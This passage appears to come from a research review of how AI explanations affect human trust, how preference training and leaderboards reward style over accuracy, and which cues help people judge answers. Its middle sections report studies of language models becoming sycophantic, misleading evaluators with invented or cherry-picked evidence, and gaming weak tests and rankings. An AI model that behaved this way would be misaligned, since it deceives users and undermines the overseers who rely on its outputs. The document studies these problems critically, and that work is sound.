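Placebic explanations, like the one at the copying machine, may also work when they come from a computer. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a prototype app that recommended meals. Some people saw no explanation for the recommendations, some a placebic one and some a real one. People reported about as much trust in the app with placebic explanations as with real ones.

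The experiment had only 30 participants, about ten per group. With so few, the researchers would usually have missed even a difference of half a standard deviation, so they can't conclude that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. They also measured reported trust, not whether people followed bad recommendations. The vague explanations of skin images are a more realistic test, since language models are more likely to give a generic reason than an empty one.

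Many newer models write out a series of steps before they answer. Readers may take these steps as a record of how the model reached its answer, but they seem to be poor at following them. In 2025 Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg asked people which step had influenced a later one, and checked their answers by testing how changes to the text affected what the model wrote next. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers didn't test whether people could tell if the final answer was correct, which is possible without knowing how the steps are connected.

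Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that users often have to use these reasoning texts to decide whether to trust an answer, although the models can't guarantee that their answers are right. Reasoning texts are usually long and often technical. If people respond to them as they did to longer explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the texts will make them more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

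### Recommendations with and without reasons

The experiments described so far took place in artificial settings, where mistakes had little consequence for the participants. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with social benefits. They had 228 people decide which of 48 real entries to a health equity competition should go on to the next round. Of these people, 72 were experts (employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve) and 156 were volunteers from the wider community.

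The evaluators worked without AI, with recommendations from GPT-4 to pass or reject each entry, or with the same recommendations and a written rationale. Evaluators who had either kind of help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those who had none. A rationale made no difference to whether evaluators followed a recommendation to reject based on an objective criterion, which they could check against the facts of the entry. They followed recommendations to reject based on a subjective criterion 12 percentage points more often when these came with a rationale.

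The experts responded the same way as the others. This seems to conflict with the dermatology study, but expertise may help less with a subjective criterion, because the rationale can't be factually wrong. Evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective reason for rejection were more likely to overrule the AI, especially when it gave a rationale. Looking more closely may have made them skeptical, or they may have looked more closely because they already had doubts.

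The published accounts differ on whether AI with rationales improved decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the experiment, analyzes 3,002 decisions and reports that both kinds of AI help led to better screening than no AI. Adding rationales made evaluators comply more with the AI but didn't improve decisions more than recommendations alone did. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the research, in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. According to Wright, the rationales led people to reject more entries that an independent panel of experts wanted to keep.

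In both accounts, the rationales raised compliance with no added benefit. The accounts differ on whether the rationales canceled the benefit of the recommendations, and different measures of quality may explain this. The panel's verdicts are also opinions, so a rejection the panel disagreed with isn't an error in the same sense as mistaking a melanoma for a mole.

### When errors become rarer

Most of these experiments used models that are several generations old. GPT-3 wrote the deceptive explanations, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 screened the competition entries. Current systems are wrong less often, which changes the balance between the benefits and harms of trusting them.

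The dermatology results can be used to estimate how laypeople's overall accuracy would vary with the AI's accuracy. If their gain from each correct AI prediction and their loss from each incorrect one stayed the same, their overall accuracy would change by these amounts, in percentage points, compared with having no AI.

| Share of predictions that are right | Prediction alone | With written explanation |
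|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| 83% (as in the study) | +4.8 | +7.7 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |
| 99% | +8.4 | +13.1 |

Written explanations would do more good than the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, even if they made nobody better at noticing errors. But this calculation counts all mistakes as equally bad, although missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor. It also assumes that people respond to each error as they did in the study, but the errors that remain in a better system may be harder to notice.

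People may also check answers less as errors become rarer. Suppose that checking an answer takes ten minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. If one answer in five is wrong, a person spends an average of 50 minutes for each error found. If one in 50 is wrong, that rises to 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. It is then reasonable to stop checking answers about recipes or film plots, but not answers about a possible cancer, where a single missed error could do far more harm than losing a day's work.

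Organizations that pay people to check AI systems have a similar problem. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it becomes harder and more expensive. The remaining failures are rare and unpredictable but can be costly.

A person who checks less may still end up with fewer false beliefs if their system is more accurate. Someone who catches half the errors of a system that is wrong 20% of the time accepts ten wrong answers in every hundred, while someone who catches none of the errors of a system that is wrong 2% of the time accepts two. But the second person depends completely on the system, and won't notice if it gets worse or if a new question is outside its competence.

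The risk of trusting a model also depends on what it does with questions it can't answer correctly. If two models can each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, but one declines to answer the other ten while the other guesses wrongly and explains each guess, a person who believes everything accepts no errors from the first model and ten from the second. Tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in October and November 2026 still found large differences in how often leading models guess instead of declining. Someone who has learned to trust a model that usually declines could therefore be misled after switching to one that usually guesses, even if both can answer the same number of questions correctly and their explanations are equally fluent.

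## What happens when AI systems are trained and ranked on human ratings

AI explanations often make people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. The way developers train these systems may be one reason. Developers usually train a language model partly on people's judgments of its answers, and those people often have little time to check whether the answers are right.

### How preference training works

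The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second AI system, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores, while limiting how far it moves from its original behavior.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people choose the first answer over the second. Suppose people choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The odds are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for the outcome of ideal training. For a cue of this kind, it implies:

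odds that an answer has the cue after training = odds before × (odds that raters choose it)^β

Here β measures how strongly the developers train for a high score. In an invented example, 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones sound confident before training, so a confident tone is a useful sign of accuracy.

| Strength of training (β) | Correct answers that sound confident | Incorrect answers that sound confident | Likelihood ratio of confidence |
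|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 2 | 90% | 36% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 94% | 1.1 |

The raters only mildly prefer a confident tone, but strong training makes almost every answer sound confident, and readers can then tell almost nothing about accuracy from the tone. If the reward model also gave a fixed number of points for accuracy, more answers would be correct, but the percentages in the table would stay the same. Real training is more complicated, because reward models learn from limited data and the bonus for a confident tone may depend on what the answer says.

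### Length, lists, jargon and confidence

Early studies looked at one cue at a time, such as length in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). One of that paper's language models, trained with a reward model built from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, wrote long answers of lower quality, according to a summary in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and Blunsom, 2023) found that an assertive tone distorted people's judgments of how many factual errors an answer contained. It also reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes answers disproportionately more assertive.

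Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people's judgments of answers with those of four reward models and three AI systems that developers use as judges. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The AI systems chose the more list-like answer 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. On average, they disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those that differed in list use, because people liked lists too.

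The researchers then examined 2,500 comparisons from the data that had trained the reward models. People had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The reward models seem to have turned such weak patterns into strong preferences. In the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model.

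To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the worse answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they did about as well as before on a general test. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, where the correction went too far.

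### Agreement with the user

Language models sometimes endorse a user's false belief, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

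They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward model favored agreement and less common on the others. So preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question. It has little effect if the model already corrects the user almost always, since there are few agreeing answers to select.

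Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty for agreeing with a mistaken user that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They didn't test it, but they cite a 2024 study in which a similar penalty worked. To apply the penalty, developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult because agreement can be implicit. As an example of the problem outside experiments, the researchers cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a model's behavior to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

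### Approving more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes errors harder to notice. A language model answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide which option was right. After training with a reward model based on votes from the public, the language model was no more accurate, but evaluators accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. Some of the arguments now contained invented or cherry-picked evidence.

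These figures are a poor guide to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the reward model was not given the stories, and that the language model was given only their openings during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the opening did not contain enough information to answer the question. The language model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could improve its score only by making its answers more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%).

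*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* repeats only one of the three original training setups and does not repeat the tests with human evaluators. In a reply included in the paper, the original researchers argue that real evaluators don't have time to check long sources either. That is a fair point about the reward model, and it applies to laypeople judging explanations, but it doesn't justify withholding the story from the language model that has to answer the question.

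### Why raters reward a cue

Even when training clearly selects for a cue, the reason may not be a psychological bias. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying, apparently because it seems to fill a gap, but this may not be why AI systems use jargon. When Bharadwaj and colleagues varied jargon separately, people chose it much less often than the reward models did. Perhaps the raters who supplied the training data preferred some answers for their content, and those answers happened to contain more jargon. A reward model can learn to reward jargon from that correlation alone.

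A preference for longer answers is also ambiguous. Raters could be responding to the additional information a longer answer may contain, to an impression of effort, or to length itself. Training on their ratings could make answers longer in all three cases.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why raters favor answers that agree with the user. Raters may like an answer that supports the user, or they may share the user's mistake and think the answer is correct. If shared mistakes matter, sycophancy should be worse when people rate answers to their own questions than when someone else rates them. The researchers propose this comparison but haven't made it.

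### Leaderboards that adjust for style

Ratings also determine public rankings of AI systems. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two models and vote for the one they think is better. A developer can therefore raise its model's rank by making it write in a style that voters like, without making it more accurate.

In 2024 the site began adjusting its rankings for style. Arena explains that the statistical model that ranks the AI systems also estimates how much differences in length and in the use of headers, bold text and lists affect the vote. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, reported that after the adjustment Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult questions and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

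LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for emojis and emotional tone. Length had the largest estimated effect (0.238), compared with 0.029 each for headers and a very positive tone. Emojis made almost no difference. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The company Scale AI also adjusts its leaderboard for length, formatting and loading time, among other factors, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

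These adjustments can take away credit that an answer deserves, for example when it won votes because it was longer and the extra text was useful. They also leave the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains on those votes will still reward the same style. And they don't prevent other ways of gaming a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that developers privately tested models on the site and disclosed only some of the scores, and that unequal access to the site's data helped some developers tailor their models to its ranking.

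### AI judges of answers and explanations

Developers also use AI systems as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people, but this can make the problem worse. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that nine AI evaluators all rewarded cover letters whose wording was closer to the job advertisement, regardless of the candidate's quality.

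*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI judges on questions about images, such as medical scans and charts. The judges saw the image and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. The table is calculated from the judges' average rejection rates.

| Explanation | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Difference |
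|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | 19.1 points |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 17.1 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | 16.9 points |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | 17.3 points |

The explanations mainly made judges more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. They did not clearly change how well judges could tell right answers from wrong ones, on a measure that corrects for this bias. Ordinary explanations had about as much influence as deliberately persuasive ones. Generic explanations with no details about the image made judges slightly less accepting, so an explanation had to seem to support the particular answer to increase acceptance.

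The judges varied a lot. Models with publicly available weights became about 20 percentage points less likely to reject wrong answers. Four of the six proprietary models became 4 to 13 points less likely to do so, and the other two became more likely. Knowing the answer helped, but on a set of easier questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered how often they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be cautious, or to answer the question first, helped only some of them.

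A high rating from an AI judge also doesn't mean that an explanation is useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that language models wrote for forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The method used to generate the explanations had earned high ratings for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility in earlier work. AI judges performed five tasks, such as estimating how far off a forecast was, with and without the explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

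In one experiment, the judges were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the real explanation and 45.8% with one written for a different week. The real explanation raised their confidence by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The mismatched explanation raised it by 0.09, which narrowly missed statistical significance. In another experiment, the researchers altered the data so that the forecasts were unreliable. Judges noticed this 30% of the time without an explanation and 15% of the time with one, perhaps because the explanations described the altered data as if it made sense.

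These judges were all AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The increases in confidence were also small, and Cai and colleagues found that mismatched explanations made judges much more likely to reject an answer. It is therefore doubtful that just any text will reassure an AI judge.

Researchers can evaluate explanations without ratings by testing whether they help predict a model's answers to other questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did this for three language models, using another AI system as the predictor. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced a model's answer improved predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. When an AI system turned the same kind of evidence into more fluent prose, the improvement was only about 2 points. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, by 18 to 24 points. A judge that rated these explanations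 for fluency could have preferred one of the least useful.

### Rewards for accuracy

Human ratings reward good qualities as well as superficial ones. Hosking and Blunsom found that preference scores reflected a fairly wide range of errors but underweighted factual ones. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the reward models favored correcting the user on most questions. Chandna and colleagues also used a reward model based on human preferences, and training with it greatly improved accuracy once the reward model had complete information. If raters and reward models have the information they need, preference training can make answers both clearer and more accurate.

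Developers can also train a model on tasks where a computer checks the result, such as programs that must pass tests or proofs that a proof checker must accept. An incorrect program then gets no credit for a confident description. But the check has to be thorough. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model based on only the two simplest tests for each program. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were wrong, and the share of its incorrect programs that human evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

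Checking a model's answer also doesn't test its explanation. A model that solves a math problem correctly but gives a misleading account of why the solution works gets the same reward as one that explains it well. For many of the questions laypeople ask, such as why a wall has cracked, there is no automatic check, so developers still have to rely on human or AI judges.

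## Tests of what helps people tell good explanations from bad ones

A warning that a chatbot is often wrong may lead people to reject more of its correct answers as well as more of its incorrect ones. It would then lower their trust without improving their discrimination, the difference between how often they accept correct answers and how often they accept incorrect ones.

### Explanations and sources

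In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 Americans eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw an AI system's answer to each question before giving their own. The researchers had prepared the AI's answers in advance, and half were wrong. Some answers were a single sentence, while others came with an explanation, three links to sources or both.

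| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Without help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible.

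Explanations raised acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers, and the two increases did not differ significantly. Sources raised acceptance of correct answers by 6.2 percentage points and lowered acceptance of incorrect ones by 10.0. The increase for correct answers was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was, so sources helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Sources also raised the share of right judgments from 44.5% to 52.6%. With both an explanation and sources, people accepted more correct and more incorrect answers than with sources alone.

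Better discrimination doesn't always lead to more correct judgments. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, their judgments would have been correct 72.1% of the time with explanations alone and 69.2% with sources alone.

Participants also rated how well each answer was justified, on a seven-point scale. With an explanation alone, the ratings barely differed on average between correct answers (5.52) and incorrect ones (5.51). With sources alone, the averages were 4.45 for correct answers and 3.90 for incorrect ones. People thought the sources justified the answers less well than the explanations did, although the sources helped them more.

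Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The participants then tried the same questions again using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for a step-by-step explanation or telling it that it was wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The study was too small to rule out a benefit, but follow-up questions can evidently make people more confident without correcting their mistakes.

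### Contradictions, omissions and invented details

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

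None of the twelve explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so finding one was a good reason to doubt an answer. Finding none was only weak evidence that the answer was right, since just 12 of the 21 consistent explanations were for correct answers. If these explanations are typical and an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, a consistent explanation raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 57%.

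Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, deliberately put faults into explanations. Each of 800 people saw an image, a description of a situation, an AI system's step-by-step reasoning about whether the situation was morally acceptable, and the system's verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Difference from sound reasoning |
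|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| With an important step left out | 39.4% | 23.9 points |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 points |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% | 50.8 points |

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, but they have to know what should be there to notice an omission. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Participants noticed invented details fairly easily, perhaps because they could compare the reasoning with the image. Someone who asks why a drug causes dizziness usually has nothing similar to compare the explanation with.

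People were also more likely to report an error when the verdict contradicted the collection of moral judgments from which the researchers took the situations. The increase was between 17 and 27 percentage points for all four kinds of reasoning. People who dislike a conclusion may thus become more suspicious of sound and faulty reasoning alike, without getting better at telling them apart. But some of their suspicions may have been justified, because reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict could contain a fault the researchers missed.

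People reported fewer errors when the reasoning was worded confidently. They reported an error 40.5% of the time when the tone was confident, 47.0% when it was neutral, and 50.4% when the reasoning was hedged with words such as "might". Tone had little effect on how far they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, these averages seem to include the sound reasoning, because people reported errors in about 58% of the faulty texts, more than in any of the three tone conditions. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, so it isn't clear that confident wording made people worse at telling sound reasoning from faulty.

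The researchers also had an AI system look for the faults, with three sets of instructions.

| Instructions to the AI system | Omissions found | False alarms on sound reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is an error | 31% | 20% | 11 points |
| Look for three kinds of fault, with definitions | 79% | 20% | 59 points |
| Check especially for missing steps | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

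People given the definitions were much better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Those told to check for missing steps found a few more omissions, but also reported many that weren't there. Park and colleagues didn't test whether a list of possible faults would help people in the same way.

### Arguments for and against an answer

An AI system can point readers to possible faults in its answer by giving arguments both for and against it. Palod and colleagues tested this with high school graduates, who judged answers to eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each right judgment. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. The other four each also saw either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument for the answer,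 or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Difference | Judgments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |
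| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |

The last column can be calculated from the acceptance rates. In the paper's main tables, accuracy is 53.8% without an explanation and 60.4% with the reasoning text.

In Palod and colleagues' figures, all four kinds of explanation widened the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers, and the full reasoning text did so as much as the two-sided explanations. These figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanations genuinely improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The summaries also led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject more incorrect ones, though the changes were smaller, whereas the researchers write that only the two-sided explanations did this.

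The significance tests are also less favorable than the conclusion suggests. In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and problems, people were significantly more accurate with two-sided explanations than with none (p = 0.032). But the published 95% confidence interval for the simple difference of 7.3 points includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0). A standard test on the raw counts gives a p-value of about 0.15 for this difference and about 0.14 for the difference between reasoning texts and no explanation, which the researchers didn't compare directly. Accuracy did not differ significantly between two-sided explanations and reasoning texts (p = 0.933).

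With groups this small, the true difference in accuracy would have to be about 14 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The results therefore don't show whether reasoning texts help people. However, in the statistical model, people were significantly less likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw only an argument for it (p = 0.017).

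The two-sided explanations and the reasoning texts differed mainly in how readily people accepted answers, whether correct or not. People who saw the reasoning text accepted about 7 percentage points more of the correct answers, and about 7 more of the incorrect ones, than people who saw the two-sided explanations. If 90% of the answers were correct and people reacted as they did in the experiment, they would be right about 72% of the time with the reasoning text and 66% with the two-sided explanations. But someone who mainly wants to avoid acting on a wrong answer would do better with the two-sided explanations.

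People's opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for the two-sided explanation and 56.5% for the reasoning text. But the AI had produced the reasoning text before answering, while a different model had written the one-sided argument afterward.

An opposing argument may help for the same reason that hearing a good explanation helps children notice what a circular one lacks. But a language model can also write objections to a correct answer. In Palod and colleagues' published example, the answer is correct, and the objections mostly list mistakes that someone could make in the calculation, such as getting a sign wrong. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether the answer contains any of these mistakes.

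### Opening sources and checking them

Kim and colleagues tested sources under favorable conditions, with real, relevant links to mostly accurate pages. Correct and incorrect answers came with links equally often, so the presence of links didn't indicate whether an answer was right, and people had to look at a source's contents to learn anything from it.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% if they had links but opened none, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to open links, so those who did may already have been more careful or more doubtful. Even they accepted the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time. The links might have been on the wrong page for their purpose, or people might have skimmed them.

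People may look at evidence more often if doing so takes less effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on each of eight claims or do more research. Two documents were available on the same screen as each verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Written explanations did not significantly change this difference, but about 56% of people who had them opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without.

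The documents may have helped people judge the verdicts, but everyone had access to them, so the experiment can't show how much. The participants also saw how certain the system was, and the claims were different from Kim and colleagues' questions. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told people to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants then looked for other signs of reliability, such as statistics, which is risky because a false claim can also contain numbers.

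Outside these experiments, a cited source may not support the claim. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found many statements the linked sources didn't support, and a 2023 case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references. Both concern older systems, so they don't show how common the problem is now. Readers can check by opening the source and looking for the claim, which usually takes less knowledge than checking whether the claim is true.

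### Several reports from one source

Several articles that repeat the same source are little better evidence than one, as with the followers of Goldman's guru. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people take this into account. In the first of five experiments, each with 240 participants, people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, another read four that cited the same expert, and a third read only one optimistic article. Everyone also read one pessimistic article. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

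The table shows how much higher the ratings were with four articles than with one.

| Experiment | Four sources | One source, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays about a tax policy | 12 points | 11 points |
| News about Japan's economy, after identifying the sources | 14 points | 11 points |
| News about a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

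In the first three rows, people were nearly as convinced by one expert cited four times as by four different experts. They were good at recognizing which sources the articles had cited, so they hadn't simply overlooked the repetition. In another experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources would be more believable, but even their ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

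People may have discounted the repeated reports somewhat, even though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Averaged over the first three rows, separate sources had an advantage of about 2 points, and the reported tests imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 5. Any discount was much smaller than it should have been if the extra articles added no evidence.

People may have given some weight to repeated claims from one source because an expert chosen by several journalists may be unusually good. This is less plausible for the student essays, whose writers had no expertise. Repetition may also have made the claims feel truer, as in experiments on the illusory truth effect. Neither explanation fits the bear experiment as well, since people there gave little extra credit for repeated reports from one witness, perhaps because the later articles obviously depended on what she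 had seen.

When a chatbot links to four articles, they may all repeat one expert's opinion. To find out, the reader has to open each link and check where the article got its information.

### Comparing the cues

The table below compares cues from these and earlier experiments. Its last column describes how each cue affects people's judgments and how strong the evidence is. For most cues, the evidence comes from ratings or from questions with known answers, not from everyday decisions.

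| Cue | What a reader can check | Can AI produce it without being right? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Whether the extra text adds relevant information | Yes, very easily | Moderate: longer explanations raised confidence but did not improve discrimination |
| Jargon | Whether the explanation still adds something when plain words replace the terms | Yes, very easily | Strong for satisfaction: jargon made circular explanations more satisfying in several large experiments |
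| Fluency | Whether the text is easy to read, which says little about its truth | Yes, very easily | Mixed: strong for repeated statements, weak for print contrast, and limited for whole explanations |
| Confidence | Whether the author's earlier confident answers proved right | Yes, unless the wording reflects the model's own probabilities | Moderate: confident wording raised trust and reduced reports of errors, but its effect on discrimination is unclear |
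| Circularity | Whether the answer adds anything to the question | Yes, a false explanation can easily avoid being circular | Strong: people usually rate plainly circular explanations lower, but this doesn't help them spot other false ones |
| Contradiction | Whether all the statements can be true together | Yes, many wrong explanations are consistent | Moderate: people noticed most deliberate contradictions, but often accepted wrong answers despite them |
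| Sources | Whether the pages exist, support the claim and are independent of one another | Links are easy to add, but support from a reliable page is harder to fake | Moderate: sources improved discrimination in one large experiment, where most were accurate |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Whether the reply fills the gap and agrees with the first answer | Yes, usually | Weak: prompting ChatGPT further rarely changed people's answers, though trying to answer a question from the text reduced the appeal of jargon |
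| Opposing arguments | Whether the objection applies to this particular answer | Yes, it can argue against correct and incorrect answers alike | Weak: one small experiment, in which reasoning texts did about as well |
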